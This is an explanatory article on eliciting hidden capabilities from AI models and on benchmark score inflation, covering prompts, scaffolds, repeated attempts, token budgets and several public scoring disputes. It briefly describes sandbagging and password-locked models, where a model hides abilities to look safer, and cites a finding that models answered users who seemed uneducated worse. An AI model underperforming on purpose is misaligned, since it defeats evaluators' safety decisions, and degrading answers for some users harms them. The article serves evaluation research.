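# Eliciting hidden capabilities in AI models, and what happens when benchmark scores become targets

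## What a capability score measures, and how it can be too low or too high

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. AI developers, and the people who check their work, use benchmarks to estimate capability, meaning what a model can do on a class of tasks such as programming, mathematics or medical diagnosis. The public usually sees the estimate as one number, such as 62% of problems solved. That number depends on both the model and elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out the model's ability. If the tester makes too little effort, the number will be too low. It can also be too high if the developer has trained the model on the test's own questions or tuned it to raise the score, and both errors can affect the same number.

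Most of these models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. There is no single correct way to run one on a test.

### What a run consists of

The tester puts each task in a prompt (the text that the model receives), lets the model generate a response and applies the scoring rule. The tester has choices at each step. The prompt may include worked examples. The tester may allow one attempt or ten, and may limit the response to a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or let it run to millions. A surrounding program, called the scaffold or harness, may give the model a web browser, a place to run code and a loop for correcting its mistakes. These choices make up the protocol, which is everything about a test run other than the model and the tasks.

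*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) used the 12,500 problems of the MATH dataset for its mathematics tests and kept a fifth of them for measurement. It reported correctness, the share of problems that a model gets right when it always picks its most probable next token. Such a percentage does not show which prompt or rule for picking tokens was used, though changing either could change the score.

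Published papers often leave that record out as well. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in applied fields such as medicine and law. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers stated when the evaluation took place. Some recent models can reason at length in writing before they answer, and users can switch this reasoning on or off; 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models disclosed which setting they had used. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a category. Gringras and Salahshoor give the hypothetical example of a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, without tools or reasoning, and then states in its abstract that language models fail at diagnosis. They did not rerun any of the studies, so the audit does not show how many conclusions would change under a better protocol.

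Even a fully documented score is an inference about capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, trace the usual practice of averaging correct answers to classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations. The theory treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε that averages out over many questions. For AI systems they propose adding terms that do not behave like chance:

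φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here i is the question, s(xᵢ) is the shift due to its phrasing, r(h) is the shift due to settings such as how randomly the model picks tokens, and g(c) is the shift due to context, such as standing instructions placed before the question. Adding a thousand questions would shrink the average of ε but would not change r(h) or g(c). A benchmark score can therefore have a narrow margin of error and still be far from the model's true capability.

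### Capabilities that a model has but does not show

Greenblatt and colleagues define capability informally, since they knew of no rigorous definition. A model exhibits a capability when it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, which excludes any prompt that in effect supplies the capability. In their example of translating single French words into English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary is not, because a model that knows no French could look the words up.

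If a working prompt exists and a given party does not know it, the capability is hidden from that party. An auditor may miss an ability that some hobbyist has already found by luck, and nobody need have concealed it. (To study the matter under control, Greenblatt and colleagues did conceal abilities, by training models to perform well only when a password appeared in the prompt.)

The line between drawing out an ability and adding one is clear in the dictionary case but less clear in others. A worked example in a prompt may only show the format of an answer, or it may teach the method. The definition also covers only prompts, so it leaves out abilities that a little further training would reveal. Testers commonly use a wider definition that also counts tools, extra computation and light training as elicitation. A capability then means what the model can do when run in some reasonable way,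 whether or not it does so by default.

When a model scores below its capability, the reason is often mundane. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent, a model acting through tools over many steps, may fail a task it is capable of because it meets a CAPTCHA or hits a rate limit. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, adds that a model may imitate what a human would say when a less human strategy would work better, or may retain an aversion to harmful tasks after training meant to make it purely helpful. The essay also considers sandbagging, in which a model strategically underperforms to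 look safer than it is.

### Why a failed search does not prove absence

A model has a capability if at least one reasonable protocol brings it out, so one genuine success is enough to show that it does. A failure rules out only the protocol that failed. A tester who has tried forty prompts knows the best result of those forty, but another prompt might do better. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), on the governance of AI systems with offensive uses, therefore treats a provider's capability evaluation as a lower bound and recommends that providers publish it as one, along with the elicitation conditions.

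Safety decisions require an upper bound on risk. Redwood Research therefore defines a capability evaluation as a test that should produce a number a model's score on some measure of risk will not exceed in a particular deployment. A test result alone doesn't establish that bound, so the tester also has to argue for it. When the concern is human misuse, the argument compares the testers' efforts with those of likely attackers. For example, a hundred full-time contractors trying to get a dangerous result out of a model probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists who might try, and are probably more skilled. Their best result is therefore a reasonable upper bound on what those attackers could achieve with the same model and the same published techniques. If better techniques appear, the tester has to run the evaluation again. If the developer releases the model for anyone to download and modify,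 no hired team can match what the whole research community could do with it.

Failed attempts to elicit a capability are evidence that the model lacks it, to the extent that those attempts resemble what others will try. Greenblatt and colleagues are right that strict proof is hard to get, but regulators rarely need it. They need to know how much evaluators searched for the capability.

### The two errors in symbols

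The shorthand below is home-made, not standard in the field. Let S(m, b, e) be the score of model m on benchmark b under protocol e. Write e₀ for the default protocol and E for the set of reasonable protocols that a stated effort allows, say two engineers for a week with a fixed computing budget. Then

elicitation gap = [the highest S(m, b, e) over all e in E] − S(m, b, e₀)

If E includes the default, the gap cannot be negative, and more effort can only widen it or leave it unchanged. A reported gap therefore means little without a description of the elicitation effort.

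For the opposite error, let b′ be a set of fresh tasks of the same kind and difficulty as b, which neither the model nor its developer has met. Then

score inflation = S(m, b, e) − S(m, b′, e)

with the same protocol on both sides. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) uses "score inflation" in much this way, for gains that lean on familiarity with the benchmark as opposed to genuine growth in capability. The hard part in practice is the match in difficulty. If the fresh tasks happen to be harder, the subtraction will report inflation where there is none.

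Some scores are too high without being inflated in this sense. Kapoor and colleagues mention that always guessing raises a model's accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions but makes the model worse at supporting clinical decisions. Fresh questions in the same format would reward guessing just as much, so the subtraction would give zero. The problem is with construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, for example by treating a good score on a mathematics benchmark as a general ability to reason mathematically.

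### An invented example

An imaginary model is tested on a public benchmark of 500 programming problems. The default protocol is a bare prompt and one attempt. The model solves 240 problems by ability. For another 70 that it could not otherwise have solved, it reproduces answers from its training data. The developer publishes 310 out of 500, or 62%. On 500 fresh problems of equal difficulty, memorized answers don't help and the model scores 48%, so score inflation is 14 points.

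A tester now spends two weeks improving the prompt and lets the model run its code and check the results. On the fresh problems, the score rises from 48% to 63%, an elicitation gap of 15 points. Someone who uses the model this way on new problems can expect 63%. The published score of 62% was within a point of that by coincidence.

| Protocol | Public benchmark | Fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 62% | 48% |
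| Best found in two weeks | 73% | 63% |

The arithmetic is general. Call the best protocol e\*. Adding and subtracting the default score on fresh tasks gives

S(m, b, e₀) − S(m, b′, e\*) = [S(m, b, e₀) − S(m, b′, e₀)] − [S(m, b′, e\*) − S(m, b′, e₀)]

The first bracket is the score inflation under the default protocol, and the second is the elicitation gap on fresh tasks. Here, the first minus the second is 14 − 15 = −1.

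The better protocol solves 75 of the 260 problems that were beyond the model's ability by default. If the 70 memorised problems are typical of those 260, about 20 of the 75 were already counted in the published score. The public score therefore rises by only 55 problems, to 365, which is the 73% in the table. The leaked answers make the elicitation gap on the public benchmark look like 11 points instead of 15.

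Correcting only one of the two errors gives a less accurate score than the developer's, which corrects neither. A tester who writes fresh problems but keeps the bare prompt reports 48%, which is 15 points too low for the careful user. A tester who works hard on the protocol but keeps the old problems reports 73%, which is 10 points too high.

Comparisons between models become less reliable too. A second imaginary model, with no leaked answers, might also have a published score of 62%, so a public ranking would show the two as tied. But after the same two weeks of work, the second model might reach 77%.

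### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise for it, is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Around 1970, at the Bank of England, he helped to estimate how much money the British public would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the apparent stability of that relation as an argument for dropping direct controls on credit. In 1972 and 1973, broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, grew far faster than the relation predicted, while the relation for a narrower measure held. Goodhart recalls in his autobiographical essay *Whither Now?* that such relations became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, and that the worst failure was nearly always in the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

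In a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Sydney, Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, identifies his paper there as the first reference to Goodhart's law. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, widened it to "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The now familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the same passage, she observed that the more an upper-second-class examination result becomes an expectation, the less useful it is for distinguishing between students.

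As Kapoor and colleagues put it, a task specified precisely enough to benchmark is also specified precisely enough to optimise for. Goodhart's law does not predict how quickly a benchmark score becomes less reliable once it is a target, or which of several mechanisms is responsible, so each benchmark needs its own evidence on both.

### Who relies on the scores, and which error hurts

Developers use scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. For a dangerous capability, such as help with building weapons, the more serious error is a score that is too low, which Greenblatt and colleagues warn could lead to catastrophic deployment decisions. A score that is too high leads to a delay or an unnecessary restriction. Developers also use scores in advertising, where they benefit from high ones. Commercial pressure therefore gives them much more reason to draw out a model's full ability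 on the benchmarks they advertise than on tests for dangerous capabilities.

Government safety institutes also have the most to lose from underestimates, which reduce their warning time. Kapoor and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, want evaluators to look for the best an agent can do because, they argue, what succeeds under favourable conditions may soon be widespread. Their agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with one avoidable human intervention. Repeating such a test hundreds of times is impractical, so benchmarks, which need many tasks, use shorter and cheaper ones.

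An inflated score usually costs a buyer more than one that is too low, because the firm pays for performance that the model won't reproduce on the firm's own unpublished tasks. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* cautions that raw scores may not be enough to choose between models that score alike. A score obtained through elaborate elicitation is also of little use to a buyer who will type plain questions into a chat window. That buyer should ask for the default score on fresh tasks, which is 48% in the invented example.

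Forecasters care about change over time. Kapoor and colleagues note that industry leaders, safety organisations and policy analysts have widely cited a graph by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of the length of task that AI agents can complete, and that decisions on funding and regulation increasingly rest on such measurements. A constant error would do little harm to a trend, since it would raise or lower every point equally, but an error that changes over time distorts the trend. If each new generation of models has seen more of the test, progress looks faster than it is. If a forecaster compares an old score from a bare prompt with a new one from a carefully tuned scaffold, the difference reflects improvements in both the models and the testing, and the forecaster cannot separate the two without running the old model again with the new scaffold.

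## How prompts, scaffolds and inference compute change a score

A tester can substantially change a language model's score without changing its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to text. The tester can reword the prompt, rewrite the scaffold or allow more inference compute, which is the computation a model uses while it works on a task. In published experiments, the gains range from nothing to more than 60 percentage points, depending on the task and on how bad the starting protocol was.

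### One sentence in the prompt

The best-known case comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. The researchers prompted the model twice for each question. The first prompt was the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continued with its reasoning. The second repeated the question and the reasoning and ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get an answer that a program could mark. In the comparison runs, the model had to answer immediately.

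"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" reports that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. Researchers call this technique chain-of-thought prompting, or zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting when the prompt contains no worked examples. The usual explanation is that a language model writes one token at a time, using everything written so far as input, so intermediate results help only if the model writes them down. The added sentence contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have had the capability, which a tester who insisted on immediate answers would have missed.

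Worked examples did even better, as long as they showed the steps. With eight such examples, the model scored 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, compared with 33.8% and 15.6% when the eight examples gave only the answers.

The sentence did not help everywhere. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on AddSub, a set of easy sums, and from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but the gain came from a default prompt that didn't work. Guessing would have scored far above 12.7%. When Kojima and colleagues replaced the phrase that asks for the answer with a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning and 52.3% with it. The size of an elicitation gap depends on the default prompt as much as on the improvement, so almost any change to a broken default will look good.

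Developers have since trained models to reason in writing before they answer, so few testers need the sentence today. Testers now choose whether to switch on the model's reasoning instead.

### Putting different improvements on one scale

Thirty points on a test of school arithmetic and five on a test of general knowledge are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted both into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

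1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the performance p\* of the same model with the enhancement, such as a better prompt.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that would bring a model to p\* without the enhancement.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′/C.

The definition assumes that the developer spends training compute as efficiently as possible, so that C is the least that buys p.

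Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments. They mostly looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the enhancement's compute-equivalent gain. Google's PaLM models are convenient for this because Google trained all sizes on the same 780 billion tokens, so training compute rises in proportion to size. On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting improved the model with 62 billion parameters (weights) by more than moving to 540 billion did, so the compute-equivalent gain is at least 540/62, or about 9. On an artificial task, joining the last letters of several words, the prompt helped the 8-billion-parameter model more than a 67-fold increase in size did.

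Most of the surveyed enhancements had a gain above 5. Some involve further training, but those in the table below leave the weights unchanged. The last column gives the cost of running the model relative to a plain prompt.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | About 2 on two benchmarks, over 26 on another | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | About 9 or more on the best cases | Up to 10 times |
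| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times |

Enhancements measured in a common unit still aren't interchangeable, because more training compute tends to improve a model at many things, whereas a prompt may help with one kind of question. The ratio also leaves out running costs, which differ widely in the table. It depends on which models were tested, too. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with results from newer models. The measure can't be used for tasks that a bare model cannot do at any size, such as playing Minecraft or running laboratory equipment. That rules out many of the scaffolds that now matter most, and studies of those have gone back to reporting gains in percentage points.

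### What a scaffold is worth

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) held the models and questions fixed and changed the scaffold. GAIA is a benchmark of 466 questions for a general-purpose assistant, which has to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. Starace, an independent researcher, used the questions with public answers from Level 1 (53 questions) and the harder Level 2 (86 questions). He gave each model three attempts at every question and registered his predictions before collecting the data.

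The first scaffold was ReAct, a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. The second, Planner-Actor-Rater, had one role to break down the task, one to carry out the pieces and one to review progress. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model wrote a complete plan without tools, then was given the plan in a fresh prompt and carried it out. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

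The choice of scaffold made the largest difference for Opus, which answered 84% of Level 2 questions correctly with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the gap, because ReAct made the most tool calls, averaging 22.0 per Level 2 attempt across the five models, against 8.8 and 6.4 for the other two scaffolds. No single scaffold suited every model. Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct at Level 2 for the Anthropic models, but its advantage for Gemini and GPT-5.5 was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini did best with planner-then-executor, at 86%. Testing every model in the same scaffold can therefore favor some models over others.

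Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The Anthropic models fit this prediction at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, depended on its scaffold at least as much as Haiku, the weakest. This is enough to reject a general rule that better models need less elicitation. It doesn't show that better models need more, because GPT-5.5, also a leading model, had gaps of only 4 and 6 points.

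The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out runs affected by a software fault. Of 6,255 planned runs, 348 did not finish, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete. The main cause was that Anthropic's servers returned a value the testing program could not read, which affected Opus and Sonnet most in the two structured scaffolds. If the affected runs count as failures, the gap for Opus halves to 14 points. Leaving them out is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model's ability, but doing so may have changed the mix of questions.

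Starace had also planned to switch reasoning on but ran every model with it off because of cost, so the results may not carry over to the way people usually run these models. The ReAct baseline also had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor instead. Most of Opus's gap is between the baseline and the other two, so some of it may be due to the tools. Haiku's Level 1 results are cleaner evidence that structure alone matters. Haiku scored only 22.6% with planner-then-executor, clearly below its score with Planner-Actor-Rater, which had the same tools.

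A less controlled comparison shows a larger gap. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold with two command lines and a file editor. The model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, some of which later turned out to have faulty tests. The best public leaderboard entry known to use the same model scored 62.2%. Top entries on that leaderboard often use more computation and prompts written for the benchmark, with separate stages for locating the fault, writing tests and retrying. The 29-point gap shows how much more a motivated team could get out of the model, but not which of the team's methods raised the score.

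The choice between light and heavy elicitation affects forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated from past scores and predicted 54% for January 2026 with light elicitation and 87% with heavy elicitation. For Cybench, a set of security exercises, the same method gave 55% and 66%. They suspect the Cybench forecasts are closer together because far fewer people had worked on scaffolds for it. If so, a small gap between recorded scores may reflect how little work testers have done on scaffolds more than what the model can do.

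### When the scaffold does the work

A scaffold can also supply ability that the model lacks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini on four sets of questions about what the characters in a story know, believe and want. Each model that wrote a scaffold saw 5% of the questions with their answers. GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 0.49 with a naive prompt to 0.91 with the best scaffold, compared with 0.62 for the larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold.

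Qian and colleagues then read the scaffolds and found that all of those for GPT-5.4-mini forced answers into the required format, which is clearly elicitation. But 54% also contained a deterministic solver, code that works out an answer by fixed rules. The questions in BigToM, one of the four sets, were so regular that the best scaffolds got every one right, often with the help of such rules. These solvers resemble the French–English dictionary that Greenblatt and colleagues excluded from reasonable prompts. A score obtained this way reflects the scaffold builder's understanding of the benchmark as much as the model's ability.

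In the same data, GPT-5.4-mini's average rose from 0.49 to 0.68 when it built its own scaffold, without help from a stronger model but still with the labelled examples. Gemini-3.5-flash, which was better to begin with, also gained on average with scaffolding, but it lost 4 points on one set and 2 on another.

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested whether a model can learn to do for itself what a simple scaffolding loop adds, by training models on records of what a scaffolded model had done. On competition mathematics, a scaffold that called a 1.7-billion-parameter model 85 times scored 43.6%. The same model, trained on those records and allowed one pass, levelled off near 36%, but a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap.

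The theoretical argument uses a map of one-way streets and asks whether any route leads from s to t. With the scaffold, the model only has to answer whether a street runs from one given junction to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, queries the streets leading out of each, and continues until it reaches t or runs out of junctions. Without the scaffold, the model has to decide from the map whether a route exists. Language models have a fixed number of layers, and under standard assumptions about numerical precision, they can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in one pass. This remains true if the model writes out some reasoning, as long as the reasoning's length grows no faster than the logarithm of the map's size. Deciding whether a route exists is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ does not contain all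 of NL. If they are right, no amount of training will make a model with these limits correct on every map.

The proof does not cover models that reason at length, and in a separate experiment on arithmetic, Gai and colleagues found that a longer chain of thought let the model catch up with its scaffolded counterpart. Still, a scaffolded score measures the model and scaffold together. That is the right thing for a safety evaluator to measure, since an attacker will also combine a model with a scaffold. Someone comparing models needs to know what the same scaffold would score with a much weaker model.

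### Several attempts at the same question

Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small, handwritten programming problems, each with tests to check a model's program. The paper also popularised pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the tests.

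If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so its pass@10 on that problem is about 65%. A benchmark average of 10% rises to about 65% only if the model has a 10% chance on every problem. A model that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the rest also averages 10%, but its pass@10 is still 10%.

In practice nobody knows the true success rate. Chen and colleagues generate n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

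pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. With 200 attempts and 20 successes, pass@10 comes to 66%.

Putting the observed success rate c/n straight into 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ underestimates, on average, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Suppose the true success rate is 10% per attempt and the tester makes only ten attempts. The true chance of at least one success in ten is then 65%. About 35% of the time, no attempt succeeds and the estimate is zero. When exactly one succeeds, the estimate is 65%, even though the ten attempts did contain a success. Averaged over all outcomes, the estimate is about 49%. The formula of Chen and colleagues gives 0 when no attempt succeeds and 100% when at least one does, so its average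 is the correct 65%.

Repeated attempts raised scores a great deal. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues had trained on program code, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. A further-trained version solved 37.7% with one attempt and produced at least one correct program in a hundred for 77.5%. When the researchers could submit only one of the hundred programs and had no tests to select it with, they chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, and solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from extra attempts therefore depended on having an oracle, a way to identify the correct answer.

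### Millions of tokens

For tasks that take an agent hours, a tester can also let each attempt run longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the widest test of this, covering up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. The study ran the five main benchmarks on six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026. Two sets of cybersecurity data came from earlier tests, one of ten models and one of five.

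The model worked in one simple ReAct-style loop, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run on the main benchmarks. When the record of its work grew too long, the model wrote a summary to replace the older part. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a second model ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row. In half the runs, the model learned after each submission whether it was right (or, for a benchmark with graded answers, how many points it had earned). In the other half, it learned only that its answer had been saved. Each combination of task, model and condition had five independent runs.

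The gains below are average score increases, in points, from the largest budget testers typically publish to the largest in the study.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 |
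| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because testers already run them with large budgets. HealthBench's typical budget is tiny, yet multiplying it by more than 600 barely raised the score. McFadyen and colleagues leave open whether the questions depend on knowledge that more thinking can't supply or whether the scaffold and the grading were at fault. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain amounts to about one and a half problems.

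Many scores were still rising at the token limit, by the study's threshold of one point per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. All ten models tested on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string, were still improving at 50 million. In these cases, the highest score in the study is a lower bound on what the same scaffold could reach with more tokens.

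Newer models gained more from larger token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. To see why, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent runs solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on every benchmark in that analysis, and on most benchmarks the added tasks were mainly hard ones. Newer models also solved the tasks within reach more reliably, except on HealthBench, but they did not consistently need fewer tokens. An evaluator who keeps the small token budget of two years ago will therefore underrate new models more than old ones, and progress will look slower than it is.

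Some of the extra computation could have gone into more attempts instead of longer ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget into ten separate runs and counted a problem as solved if any run solved it, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 0.42 to 0.61. On FrontierMath the average rose only from 0.63 to 0.65, and three of the four newest models did worse, presumably because a tenth of the budget was too little to finish a hard problem.

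### Does feedback give the answer away?

People who ask a model a hard question seldom know whether its answer is correct, and they can't tell it whether each of a dozen attempts is right. A score obtained with such feedback may therefore measure performance under conditions that no user has.

The runs without feedback test part of this objection. On FrontierMath, the larger budget helped about as much without feedback as with it, so the gain there did not depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, roughly half of the gain depended on feedback. Submitting further answers after the first raised the score on that benchmark by 25.2 points with feedback and by 9.3 without, and the long runs consisted mostly of many short attempts, which looks much like guessing until an answer is marked correct. Feedback also gave a smaller but reliable advantage on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gain was 16.0 points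 with feedback and 12.7 without.

In the runs without feedback, the model had no oracle while it worked, but the scoring rule acted as one afterwards, as in pass@k. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct answers.

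So the objection has force where nobody can check the result. A patient with a list of ten possible diagnoses, one of them right, is not much better off. But a programmer can run tests, and a mathematician can have a program verify a formal proof. Whether a model has captured the flag can also be checked, so the feedback included in all the cybersecurity runs is realistic. Testing dangerous capabilities of this sort without feedback would deny the model information that an attacker has.

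### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased reasoning model, o3, had solved just over 25% of the FrontierMath benchmark. No earlier model had scored above 2%. In April 2025, after o3's release, Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark, ran its own test of o3 and got about 10%.

Both figures could be accurate. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more inference compute, and that the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 in the earlier version and 290 in the later one. OpenAI said that it had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use, so the two tests measured slightly different models. Results from McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the computing budget could explain part of the gap. They note that an early FrontierMath scaffold allowed 100,000 tokens, while testers now commonly allow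 a million. In their own runs, which used other models, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens added more than 11 points.

The dispute became bitter because OpenAI, which had funded FrontierMath, could see most of its problems and solutions. Epoch made the funding public only around the time of the o3 announcement and later conceded that it should have been more open. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was holding back a set OpenAI had not seen.

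Access to a benchmark makes score inflation possible but doesn't prove it happened. A developer can also gain from seeing a benchmark without training on it, for instance by tuning a scaffold to the kind of problem it contains. The 15-point difference combines the effects of changes in the model, protocol and problems with any advantage from access. To separate these effects, someone would have to run the December model and the released one on the same unseen problems under both protocols.

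### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The second dispute is easier to assess because one tester published both scores for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover by acting. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, in September 2026.

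The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts conversations that grow too long. This compaction is similar to the summaries in the AI Security Institute's study.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for the second arrangement two months earlier, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as its example. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol completed all six. Developers who build on OpenAI's interface can switch on both features, so a test without them measures the model under a limitation that its users can avoid. Neither feature contains information about the games'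 rules, so switching them on is elicitation rather than help with the answers.

Higher spending doesn't explain the higher score, since the run that reached 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the one that reached 62.7% cost about $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that in the same data, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. That run had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of its advantage presumably came from keeping a fuller record of the game.

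The argument for the Standard harness is that it makes scores comparable by treating every company's model alike, whereas the adapter's results also depend on how well a provider has built its memory features. Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside a score of 7.8% for Sol, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage repeated the pairing without a caveat. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, about 55 points. The other 37 points of the apparent gain came from changing the harness. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels, but the quotation does not mention a harness.

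The 99.9% score is the better estimate of what Astra can do in these games, since one reasonable protocol is enough to show a capability. However, it is not comparable to a rival's score from the Standard harness until someone tests the rival with the same chance to remember what it has done.

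## Fine-tuning as a test for hidden capabilities

Better prompts, scaffolds and larger token budgets leave a model's weights unchanged. A tester with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning sometimes teaches the model the task instead of revealing an ability it already had, but it involves less guesswork than searching for a better prompt, which is largely guesswork because a failed prompt gives little hint of what to try next. Training examples specify the responses the tester wants, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make such responses more probable, so the tester doesn't need to know why the model failed to produce them before.

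Fine-tuning can give the wrong result in two ways. Training may fail to bring out an ability the model has, so the tester underestimates the model. A long training run may also teach the model an ability it lacked, which the tester may then mistake for a hidden one.

### Locking an ability behind a password

To learn how often training brings out a hidden ability, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Few natural cases exist, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own, which they call password-locked models. They built them in four steps:

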